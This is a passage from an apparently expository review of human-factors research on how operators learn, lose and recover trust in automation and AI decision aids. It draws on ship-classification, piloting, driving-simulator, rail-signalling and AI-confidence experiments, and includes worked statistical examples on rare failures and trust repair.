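| Experiment 2, constant | 75% for 160 | 26% | 9% | 4% | 13% |
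| Experiment 3, large drop | 90% for 40, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Experiment 3, medium drop | 90% for 40, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 | 48% | 13% | 9% | 26% |
| Experiment 3, small drop | 90% for 40, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 | 21% | 5% | 11% | 47% |

The two-speed rule is the best single description of these students as a group, but it was not the best fit for a majority of them in any condition. An instructor or designer who assumed that every operator learns this way would be wrong about most of them.

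The students in the last column seem to have ignored the evidence. Strickland and colleagues suggest that some of them may not have been trying to learn. In the third experiment, though, the share of non-learners rises from 4% to 26% to 47% as the drop in reliability gets smaller. These students had heard at the start that the automation was 90% reliable. In the small-drop condition, a student who answered 90% every time would have been correct for 120 of the 160 decisions and 20 points too high for the other 40, so she had little to gain from learning. The scoring method may also have counted some weak learners as non-learners, because it penalizes each adjustable number in a rule, and a rule without learning has fewer of them.

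### Whether reacting to the latest outcome is a mistake

Reacting strongly to recent outcomes makes sense if the automation's failures come in runs. Strickland and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has tampered with a decision aid. An operator who attends mainly to the last few outcomes would notice quickly, while one who weighs all her experience equally would take a long time because her long record of good results would outweigh the new errors.

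In the ship experiments, the same habit led students to lower their estimates after an error, which was the wrong direction. Hutchinson and colleagues had fixed the number of correct answers in each small block, so an error made the next answer slightly more likely to be correct. The effect was strongest in the 90% phases of the third experiment, where the automation made exactly one error in every ten decisions. After that error, it was certain to be right for the rest of the block. The students could hardly have known this, and the habit may serve them well elsewhere, but the result shows that people apply it without checking whether it suits the automation they are using.

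The way students answered may also have affected which rule performed best. The slider returned to 50% before each estimate, so a student had to move it even if her opinion had not changed. In Gallistel's experiments, the slider stayed where the participant had left it. Critics argue that leaving it in place discouraged small adjustments and so made people's beliefs seem to change in jumps. However, resetting the slider may pull estimates towards 50%. Strickland and colleagues repeated their analysis allowing for systematic distortion of the estimates, and the two-speed rule still performed best overall.

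### Learning when the automation is right

All of these rules produce a single overall estimate of reliability. That was enough for the students in the ship experiments, because the automation's errors were unrelated to the ships' features. An operator whose aid works better in clear weather than in fog also needs resolution, and has to learn how the aid's reliability varies with conditions.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, explain how ordinary memory could produce both kinds of knowledge. In their model, an operator stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. A memory becomes easier to retrieve each time a similar experience occurs and harder to retrieve as time passes:

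activation = log(sum of t^(−d) over past occurrences) + random noise

Here t is the time since each occurrence and d sets how fast memories fade. The operator forms an expectation by blending the outcomes she remembers, giving more weight to memories that are active and that resemble the present situation. She can therefore expect an aid to perform well in clear weather and poorly in fog without any special ability to judge machines.

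Lebiere and colleagues based the model on a search task in which people chose between two sources of help. An automated assistant pointed to the target at once but was right only 70% of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. The model's overall estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to the ratings people gave after the same amount of experience.

Many AI systems report how confident they are in each answer, but this confidence is often systematically too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this and tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones.

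Two hundred adults recruited online each completed 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so looking at them did not help. The AI was right half the time, so accepting or rejecting every answer would give a score of about 50%. Participants could do better only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

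Li and Steyvers assigned each participant to one of four AIs. With the standard AI, it was best to believe the AI when its confidence was above 50%. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident AI. The fourth AI's confidence was reversed, so it was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. A participant who had fully learned their AI's pattern could have been right 97% of the time in any group.

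| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence within 50 trials and ended up doing about as well as those with the standard AI. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they were right on at most 60% of trials 31 to 50. Of the participants with the reversed AI, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

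### How people reinterpret a confidence figure

Li and Steyvers describe what participants learned with a delta rule that has two parts. A participant translates the AI's reported confidence c into her own estimate v of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Her baseline trust, b, raises or lowers her estimate regardless of the confidence the AI reports. Her sensitivity to that reported confidence is w. If b is 0 and w is 1, she accepts the reported figure as it is. If w is 0, she ignores it, and if w is negative, higher confidence lowers her estimate. After each trial, she adjusts b and w in proportion to her error, which is the difference between the outcome and v. The change in w also depends on how far the reported confidence was from 50%.

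Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. A participant with these values would think an AI that reports 50% confidence is right about 65% of the time. With the overconfident AI, b fell to −1.9 over the 50 trials and w rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. A participant with these final values would believe the AI when its confidence was above about 66%. This cut-off corrects for most of the AI's overconfidence, but the best cut-off was 75%.

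In the reversed group, learners ended with an average w of −2.15 and non-learners with 0.01. The non-learners had therefore realised that high confidence did not mean what they had assumed and stopped using the figure, but they had not learned to interpret it in reverse. Li and Steyvers attribute the difference to learning rates. When the AI was wrong, learners changed their sensitivity to its confidence about 30 times as fast as non-learners. But Li and Steyvers estimated these rates from the same judgements they had used to sort people into the two groups, so the rates describe the difference between the groups without explaining why only some people learned.

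Participants adjusted their baseline trust more after failures when the AI was overconfident (a learning rate of 0.46 when it was wrong and 0.29 when it was right), but more after successes when it was underconfident (0.14 when wrong and 0.51 when right). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that are most informative about the AI, such as confident errors from an overconfident AI. If so, failures may have a greater effect in most experiments partly because the automation is usually right, which makes its failures more informative.

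### What short sessions leave out

The participants who classified ships were students earning course credit, and none made more than 160 decisions. Li and Steyvers's participants were older, 43 on average, typically finished in nine minutes, and could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents. None of these people risked causing an accident or losing their career by misjudging the automation, and they learned the correct answer immediately after every decision.

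Experienced operators may learn by a different rule. Researchers who found support for Gallistel's rule usually gave each participant thousands of trials. Strickland and colleagues suggest that an expert confident in her estimate has little reason to keep adjusting it, and may wait for a sign that something is wrong. The students also had only one task, whereas operators with several may stop keeping track of the automation when they are busy and keep using their old estimate.

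It is also unclear whether beliefs settle over longer periods. Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that researchers have assumed trust converges over time from studies that typically last only hours or days. They suggest that on a long space mission, small early differences might instead lead to quite different levels of trust.

The ship experiments also don't cover rare failures, since their automation was wrong at least one time in 20. Suppose an operator updates by the delta rule at a rate of 0.03, and her system fails once in 200 decisions. After each failure, her estimate of its reliability falls by about 3 percentage points, and within 100 successes it is back above 99.8%. If the system failed once in 2,000 decisions, her estimate would fall and recover in the same way, and she would spend nearly all her time believing that it almost never fails.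 With this rule, which works well for a ship classifier that is wrong one time in four, she could not tell the two systems apart, even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

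## Why ordinary use often fails to teach operators the truth

An operator who remembered every use of the system and weighted each one equally would judge rare failures better than one who follows the delta rule, but she would still need far more experience than most jobs provide. She would also need to find out when the system was wrong, keep using it after it failed, and work out what caused each failure.

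### Failures are rare

If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, an operator has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing no failure in her first 200 uses. Another 16% of operators will see exactly one failure, so their observed failure rate will be 1 in 200, five times the true rate. No operator's observed rate can match the true rate after 200 uses, because that would require a fifth of a failure.

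A record without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If automation fails at a rate of roughly 3/n, an operator will still see n uses in a row without a failure one time in 20. That rate is the solution f of (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, and any higher rate would make such a run less likely.

| Uses without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
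| 60 | 4.9%, or about 1 in 21 |
| 200 | 1.5%, or about 1 in 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or about 1 in 1,000 |

An operator who uses the system twice every working day would need about six years without a failure to reach the last row. If a software update changes the system during that time, she may have to start over.

Resolution is just as hard to acquire. Suppose the system never fails in clear weather but fails once in every 20 uses in fog, and that one use in 50 is in fog. Its average failure rate is again 1 in 1,000. In 200 uses, the operator meets fog about four times and most likely sees no failure. She needs 59 uses in fog, or about 3,000 uses in all, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

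### What airline pilots had not learned

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, looked for gaps of this kind in pilots' knowledge of the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. The system has many modes, and each controls the aircraft differently. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training for the 737-300. Sarter and Woods added unusual events to the flight and questioned the pilots during its quieter phases.

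Few of the pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most had trouble with seven other tasks. One was to explain how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes the engines towards takeoff thrust, so a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect it, or the throttles will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, and only three of those realised the mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indications disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

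The experienced pilots did much better than the newcomers on only three tasks. For example, all 14 experienced pilots could program an intermediate descent to avoid other traffic, while five of the six newcomers could not. The experienced pilots were also less likely to enter a new target and then forget to engage the mode that would use it. Pilots have reason to do these things on ordinary flights, whereas very few ever abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. We would expect this pattern if people learn from use only what they encounter in it, although with six newcomers the study could easily have missed moderate benefits of experience on the other tasks.

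The pilots also seem to have been unaware of these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys of pilots had led them to expect. The method may account for some of these problems, because several tests asked pilots to describe what they would do. A pilot who forgets the autothrottle when answering a question might still hold the throttles back by hand if they began to move. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not know that the throttles will advance has no reason to be ready for it.

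A later review for the US Federal Aviation Administration reached a similar conclusion. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, the reviewers found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it behaved. Most pilots said they had learned to handle it mainly on the job and that becoming competent took about a year of airline flying, he reported. The 14 experienced pilots in the simulator probably had about that much practice.

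### What drivers forgot

Drivers can also lose accurate knowledge that they started with. In the on-road study of adaptive cruise control, drivers forgot limitations they had read about in the manual but not encountered while driving. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) reports that trust had stabilised after 185 kilometres, or three and a half hours of driving. That is long enough to learn how the system behaves in ordinary traffic but far too short to encounter its rarer failures, so the drivers' trust had settled before they could see most of the relevant evidence.

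Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also describes a simulator experiment in which 51 drivers used the same cruise control on three motorway drives over six weeks. Beforehand, one group read a correct description of the system, another read one that left out its problems, and a third read one that included problems that never occurred. All the drivers had a visual side task, and Beggiato treated doing less of it as a sign that a driver expected trouble.

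The correctly informed drivers did less of the side task when a difficult situation was approaching. Those who had read the incomplete description did so only after they had experienced such a situation once. By the end, the other two groups' mental models had moved towards that of the correctly informed group. These drivers learned from use, but they encountered the system's real problems during the drives rather than having to wait years for them.

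The third group gradually dropped the imaginary problems from their mental models and were already less prepared for them on the second drive. Forgetting made these drivers' beliefs more accurate, but it had the opposite effect on the real road, where the limitations described in the manual were real and the route did not expose them. A driver cannot use her own experience to tell the two cases apart, because in both she has been warned of a problem and has not seen it happen.

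Longer use helps somewhat. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) reports that new owners' knowledge of adaptive cruise control improved in some respects over six months. But *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes many drivers as misjudging their own vehicle's automation. Experiencing a failure also seems to help. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that the mental models of 26 users and non-users became more accurate after a situation in which the system failed.

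### Outcomes the operator never sees

The students who classified ships saw the correct answer after every decision. In many jobs, operators learn the correct answer for only some decisions, and the automation's advice often determines which ones.

Suppose an aid screens 1,000 bags, 20 of which contain a prohibited item. Staff open the bags it flags and let the others through.

| | Prohibited item | No prohibited item |
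|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so staff open the bag | 15 | 35 |
| Cleared, so nobody opens the bag | 5 | 945 |

The aid is right about 960 bags, or 96% of them. But the staff open only 50, and it was right about 15 of those, or 30%. Someone who judged the aid by those 50 bags would think it very poor, yet she would have no evidence of its most dangerous weakness, that it misses a quarter of the prohibited items. Her experience would therefore lead her to distrust its warnings but give her no reason to doubt it when it clears a bag. More experience of the same kind would only make her more confident that the aid is right 30% of the time.

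If staff also opened a random sample of cleared bags, they would eventually find some of the misses. This would take a lot of work, because only 5 of the 950 cleared bags are misses, and a sample of 100 has about a 43% chance of including at least one.

### When distrust stops the evidence

What an operator sees next depends on whether she relies on the aid. Distrust can therefore last even when it began with bad luck, while an operator who trusts the aid too much keeps using it and may discover her mistake.

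Suppose 100 operators are each right 75% of the time on their own. Each tries an aid on ten cases, learns the outcomes, and keeps using it only if it was right at least eight times. If the aid's true accuracy is 80%, about 32 operators will give it up. Based on their trials, these operators will estimate its accuracy at 65% on average, and they will get no new evidence to correct that estimate.

If the aid's true accuracy is 70%, about 38 of the 100 operators will wrongly keep it. But they will go on seeing its results, and after another 200 cases the accuracy they have observed will probably be within a few points of 70%. Operators are about equally likely at first to wrongly keep the aid or wrongly abandon it, but a researcher who surveyed them a year later would find mostly unjustified distrust.

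This correction works only if operators notice the aid's errors. In two experiments with a simulated process plant, Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Overtrust can therefore also last, unless operators notice errors without looking for them. In these experiments, operators also used the automatic controls they trusted and rejected those they distrusted in favor of manual control.

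With a few exceptions, the operators' trust changed very little with experience. This could be because operators who distrusted the automation used it less, and so had less chance to revise their distrust. But trust would also have stayed stable among operators who had judged the automation correctly from the start, so the stability does not show that operators had stopped learning.

Operators can avoid a single function in the same way. The pilots in the simulator study relied on a few familiar modes, and Sarter and Woods suggest that this let them work around the parts of the system they did not understand. This is a sensible way to fly safely on an ordinary day, but it keeps pilots from discovering their mistakes about the other modes.

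### Rail signallers who step in

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied British railway signallers who had worked for years with Automatic Route Setting, a system that sets the routes for timetabled trains and decides which should go first when some are late. Signallers rarely turn it off completely. When they disagree with it, or expect to, they set a route before it can act or disable it on one section of track. The system does not show in advance which route it will choose, so a signaller who steps in early may never find out whether it would have chosen correctly.

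The researchers observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of the system, at eight workstations in four control centres. In each of 24 observations lasting 90 minutes, an observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening, but the share spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system.

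Balfe and her co-authors compared signallers who had worked at the same station at the same time of day, and so faced nearly the same traffic. Those who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they trusted the system and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. Signallers generally agreed that it performed well in normal running and badly during disruption, which suggests that long use had given them some resolution. But they disagreed widely about how predictable it was, even after five years or more.

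Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence for trust in real safety-critical systems. But trust could equally improve understanding. A signaller who lets the system act has more chances to see and understand its decisions than one who keeps stepping in and mostly sees her own.

There are other reasons for caution. The signallers rated their own understanding and nobody tested it, and the pilots' results show how inaccurate such ratings can be. The researchers compared only eight low interveners with five high ones, using answers to 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour. Nine of these 57 comparisons reached the usual threshold for significance, when about three would be expected to do so by chance. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation with trains running smoothly both times, intervened much more on one occasion than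 the other, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Working out what went wrong

When an operator does see a failure, she still has to decide what to blame, a problem psychologists and computer scientists call credit assignment. She may blame one function, the whole component or the entire system, and she may expect the failure to recur every time or only in certain conditions.

Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

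Operators can often reasonably limit their distrust to one component, because functions that share a sensor or a motor tend to fail together. But they have to know which functions share parts. The flight management system's controls include a panel for simple commands and a keyboard unit for programming the route. Engineers designed these as parts of one system, but Sarter and Woods note that pilots regard them as separate systems. A pilot who saw a fault while using the panel might therefore not suspect the keyboard unit, even if both depended on the faulty part.

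An operator may also think automation has failed when it is working as designed. The flight management system can change modes without a command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or to keep it at a safe speed. A pilot who misses the change may mistake the aircraft's next movement for a malfunction and so overestimate how often the system fails.

It is even harder for operators to work out which conditions make an aid fail. If an aid fails on a foggy night in heavy traffic, the cause could be fog, darkness, traffic, or any combination of them, which gives seven possible explanations even if nothing else matters. If it fails again on a foggy night in light traffic, the operator can rule out the four explanations that involve traffic, leaving fog, darkness, or the two together.

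If the aid always fails when the responsible condition is present, one success in daytime fog rules out fog alone as the cause, and one success on a clear night rules out darkness alone. But if the condition causes a failure only one time in ten, a single success is weak evidence. The operator would need 29 successes in daytime fog to rule out fog alone with 95% confidence, and about as many on clear nights to rule out darkness alone.

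In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues tested how an AI's error patterns affect people who take its advice. They varied how simple it was to describe the conditions in which the AI made errors, and how consistently it made them in those conditions. People worked better with an AI whose errors followed a simple and consistent pattern, because they could learn when to override it.

A less accurate aid can therefore be more useful. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time and its errors follow no pattern that an operator can detect. Another is right 85% of the time because it is always wrong in fog, which makes up 15% of cases, and always right otherwise. An operator who is right 75% of the time in any weather does best with the first AI by always following it, which gives her a score of 90%. With the second, she will score about 96% once she has learned to ignore it in fog.

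## Whether a formed perception can be revised

After an operator has formed a view of a system, new evidence can change her estimate of its reliability, her trust in it, or how much she relies on it. Researchers studying revision often measure only one of these, and many call it "trust" regardless of which one they measured.

An operator's estimate of an aid's accuracy, her reliance on the aid and her trust in it can each change without the others changing. Suppose she is right 75% of the time on her own and believes that the aid is right 95% of the time. She then reads a log of its errors and concludes that the real figure is 80%. Her estimate has fallen, but she still has good reason to follow the aid because it is more accurate than she is. If her manager orders staff to check every answer, she will rely on the aid less although her estimate is the same. If she grows comfortable with the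 aid again after a few uneventful weeks, her trust has recovered, whether or not she remembers the figure in the log.

The same thing happens in experiments. Among the students who classified ships, acceptance of advice and estimates of reliability diverged after a period of low reliability. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people worked with a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run. The drops affected their trust, as well as how often and when they switched between the robot's levels of autonomy. But their trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Someone whose trust recovers in such a task may have learned that she can cope with the robot, but nothing new about how often it fails.

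### The first failure

The first-failure effect is the large drop in trust or reliance after the first failure an operator encounters. De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, also describe it as a lasting influence, with the first failure anchoring how the operator deals with the system afterwards. There is much better evidence for the initial drop than for the lasting influence.

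Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way with a robot's guidance and then measured their trust in a second round. A single robot failure caused a significant loss of trust. In a simulated emergency, half of the participants reported less trust after the robot had performed poorly, and reported trust correlated strongly (about 0.75) with the decision to use the robot for guidance. Someone who refuses the robot can't see it do better, so a first failure could have lasting effects even on someone who would otherwise have changed their mind quickly.

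Surprise probably explains part of the drop. De Visser's team recorded the brain activity of 19 people as they watched four algorithms judge which way an arrow was pointing. Two of the algorithms were right 90% of the time and two 60%. The electrical response that researchers associate with noticing an error averaged 6.3 microvolts for errors by the 90% algorithms and 3.6 microvolts for errors by the 60% algorithms. People seem to pay more attention to errors when they are rare, and the first error is usually the least expected.

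The same experiment is evidence against a lasting anchor. Cover stories attributed one algorithm of each kind to top programmers and the other to poor ones. The stories affected trust at first, but after participants had watched an algorithm once, for 160 decisions, their ratings followed its actual performance. Conditions were ideal for correcting a first impression, because participants could see the arrow themselves and could hardly miss an error, and even the better algorithms made about 16 errors in each block.

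### Whether an early failure does more damage

If first impressions act as an anchor, a failure should do more damage early in an operator's experience than late. Two robot experiments by largely the same team had contradictory results on this. In its review of earlier work, *How Can I Trust You?* reports that late failures were more harmful in the 2012 experiment, while early failures were more harmful in the 2013 one.

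The difference may come entirely from how the studies measured trust. In the 2012 study, participants filled in a questionnaire after the run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, objected that a rating given afterwards hides changes during the run and can give too much weight to its beginning or end. They tracked changes in trust during the run and added them up. But this total is also biased, because a late failure leaves few ratings that could reflect the lower trust.

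Suppose a person's trust is 6 out of 7, falls to 4 after a failure, and regains half a point at each later rating. She reacts the same way whenever the failure happens.

| | Eight trust ratings | Last rating | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early failure | 6, 6, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6 | 6 | 43 |
| Late failure | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4.5 | 4.5 | 44.5 |

Trust falls by a third in both rows. A researcher who looked at the last rating would conclude that late failures are more harmful than early ones, while one who looked at the sum would conclude that they are less harmful.

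*How Can I Trust You?* avoided the problem by comparing the rating just before a failure with the rating just after it. The early and late drops did not differ significantly, but each group had only 20 drivers, and they varied a lot. Based on a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures, the late drop could be anywhere from 19 percentage points larger than the early one to 12 points smaller. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect of when in the drive a failure happens, but not a moderate one.

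An impression may also carry over from one session to the next. For *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) recruited 201 people online for three sessions within a week. In each session, participants searched twice for a house that met a list of requirements, such as a rent limit and a minimum stay. Only one of the 12 houses met them all, and finding it earned a 25 pence bonus. Participants could ask an automated adviser to suggest a house and check its suggestion by opening the details. The adviser's accuracy varied between groups and sessions, and participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire at the end of each session.

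Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that first impressions were highly influential and that trust rose and fell slowly over the sessions. But when accurate sessions followed a faulty first one, trust recovered and even improved significantly. A strong first impression was also reasonable. Each session had two searches, so a participant who asked for help on both had seen only two suggestions after the first session and six by the end. Two bad suggestions out of six should still lower her opinion of the adviser, whatever their order.

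An early error can affect a person's impression of a system only if they recognise it as an error. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) note in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* that knowledge of a subject affects how confidently people detect a system's errors, and they designed a controlled experiment on order effects around this point. A novice may miss early errors that a specialist would notice, and so may form a good first impression of the system despite them.

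### A few confident errors

The best evidence of lasting damage comes from a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). Each participant saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers. For each question, they decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then saw the result.

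The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and it generally reported higher confidence when it was right (45% to 85%) than when it was wrong (20% to 55%). One group saw 60 normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. The first group bet 7 cents on average and the second bet 5. In an analysis that compared participants with their own earlier bets, the drop was 1.4 cents.

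In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows how participants did after the 40th question, long after they had seen those answers.

| Confidently wrong answers seen | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% |
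| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error had a small, statistically nonsignificant effect on bets. Five confident errors lowered bets substantially, and more than five did not lower them further.

The row for five errors shows that participants' trust stayed lower even after their knowledge of the AI had recovered. The AI's right and wrong answers overlapped only between 45% and 55% confidence, so a participant who had fully learned its normal pattern could expect to judge about 91% of them correctly. Participants who had seen five confident errors were again close to that limit, at 90%, but they still bet about 1.5 cents less than people who had never seen such an error.

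This caution cost them money. If a lost bet cost as much as a won bet paid, and bet size was unrelated to accuracy, the group that saw no confident errors would earn about 5.7 cents per question after question 40, and the group that saw five would earn about 4.2 cents. The second group would have earned 5.4 cents with the same accuracy and bets of 6.8 cents, so most of its loss came from betting less.

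It is less clear that the participants' caution was a mistake. They had seen the AI go badly wrong five times in a row without explanation, and the good answers that followed could not rule out more such failures.

Underconfidence did less harm than overconfidence. Bets fell less after the AI gave five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence than after it made five confident errors. Participants who saw the underconfident answers later earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 when the AI gave neither kind of answer.

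### Drivers whose trust came back

Trust recovered much more fully in driving simulators. The 40 drivers in *How Can I Trust You?* could watch videos on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway, but they remained responsible for safety. In the final 15-minute drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. The drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 at eight points, including 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve.

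Among the 20 drivers who experienced the swerves early in the drive, trust fell immediately after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second, it was already significantly higher than at the previous rating, so the second failure seems to have reduced trust much less than the first. Trust kept rising over the next ratings until it had fully recovered. The drivers also watched the road more when the car failed, but this extra monitoring ended about as quickly as it had begun, before their trust had fully recovered.

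An earlier drive in the same experiment shows that trust and reliance can change a good deal without any such failure. In heavy rain, with slight swerves that stayed within the lane and half of the drivers' pay apparently at stake, average trust was 3.8, compared with 5.7 in good weather. Drivers took over manual control an average of 3.3 times instead of 1.3, and looked at the video 27% of the time instead of 42%. The slight swerves also gave drivers information about the car, so it's unclear how much of the change came from judging the car less reliable and how much from being more cautious in dangerous conditions.

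In two experiments in a German driving simulator, with 31 and 47 participants, trust fell and recovered in the same way after a milder failure. The car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped safely at the side of the road. Participants answered a short trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7, each time the car overtook another vehicle. In the second experiment, some participants had learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could disrupt the sensors, and had already experienced such a stop in practice.

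| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | Next rating | Last rating of the automated drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
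| Second experiment, no malfunction, no explanation | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |

Trust fell by about half a point after an unexplained malfunction but was back to its old level by the next rating. When people were given an explanation, trust did not fall significantly. At the end of the drive, trust did not differ significantly between people who had experienced an unexplained malfunction and those who had experienced none, though these groups had only 11 to 16 members. The data from the second experiment are compatible with the malfunction having lowered trust at the end by almost a full point, which is more than the initial drop.

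In the first experiment, the car asked participants to take back control once early in the drive and once at the end. Their trust recovered after the first request, but after the second it was still falling at the final rating, when they had had little time to see the car drive well again.

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) also found that fault-free operation restored trust after a fault. Lee repeated Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, once with 12 male students and once with engineering students, and ran another experiment with partly automated cars. In the process-control tasks, whether a fault occurred and what kind it was had relatively small effects on trust.

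These results do not show that the recovered trust was accurate. Two swerves towards the next lane in a 33-kilometre drive is a terrible record. If such failures happened at random at that rate, about one drive in four would have none in the 24 kilometres after the second swerve, so the lack of further swerves was weak evidence that the car had become safe. The drivers were right to become more vigilant during the swerves, but a driver who judged the car by the whole drive should have finished it with less trust than she had at the start.

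### Why trust lasted in one case and returned in another

The betting game and the driving experiments conflict less than they seem to, partly because the failures differed in number and spacing. In the game, the damage was clear after three or more confident errors but not after one, and the German drivers had only one malfunction. The drivers in *How Can I Trust You?* had two failures, but these were minutes apart with normal driving in between, whereas the players saw the errors one after another.

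The failures also differed in what they showed people about the systems. A car that stops safely at the roadside has failed, but it has also shown that its safeguards work. When an AI was wrong while reporting 90% confidence, it undermined the figure participants were using to decide when to believe it, so they then had to doubt every confident answer.

Severity seems to affect how far trust falls more than whether it recovers. The safe stop lowered trust by roughly a tenth and the swerves by about a third, and trust recovered after both. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different questions. Drivers in a simulator also faced no physical danger, and a real swerve at 130 kilometres an hour might make a driver stop using the system permanently.

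In almost all of these experiments, feedback made it easy for participants to revise their perceptions. They saw the arrow, felt or saw the swerve, or learned the answer after each bet. They also kept encountering the automation after it failed, so they could see it improve. In ordinary work, an operator who has lost trust may switch the system off and miss any improvement, so the experiments probably overstate how often trust recovers when people have that option.

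The words "slow" and "quick" suggest a larger difference in time than these experiments measured. The betting game took 6.7 minutes on average, so the 45 questions after the confident errors lasted about five minutes. The drivers' trust recovered within a 15-minute drive, and the players' bets might also have recovered if the game had continued for another ten minutes. The longest experiment, the house search, lasted a week, and its participants made six searches.

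### Apologies, explanations and promises

Designers can have a system respond to its own errors instead of waiting for good performance to restore trust. Researchers call this trust repair. The term implies that trust should return to its earlier level, which is the right aim only if that level was justified.

An apology contains no information about how often a system fails, so if it raises the operator's trust, it gives her no basis for a more accurate estimate and may make her estimate less accurate. An explanation can give her information that she could not easily get from experience. A driver who knows that white surfaces confuse the sensors can expect trouble behind a white lorry and relax elsewhere, which would improve her resolution. The German experiments measured trust in the car generally, so they did not test this. They show that an explanation before a failure can prevent a drop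 in trust, but a false explanation might have worked equally well.

A promise that a fault has been fixed is useful if it is true, but one more failure can remove most of its value. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and an operator is promised that an update has raised this to 99%. If she thinks the promise is as likely to be true as false, her estimate of the aid's accuracy rises to about 90%. Then the aid makes another error, which is 20 times as likely if the update has not worked. She should now give the promise only a 5% chance of being true, and her estimate falls back to 81%. She would also have much less reason to believe a second promise. Repeated apologies may lose their effect in a similar way if the operator took the first one as a sign that someone would fix the problem.

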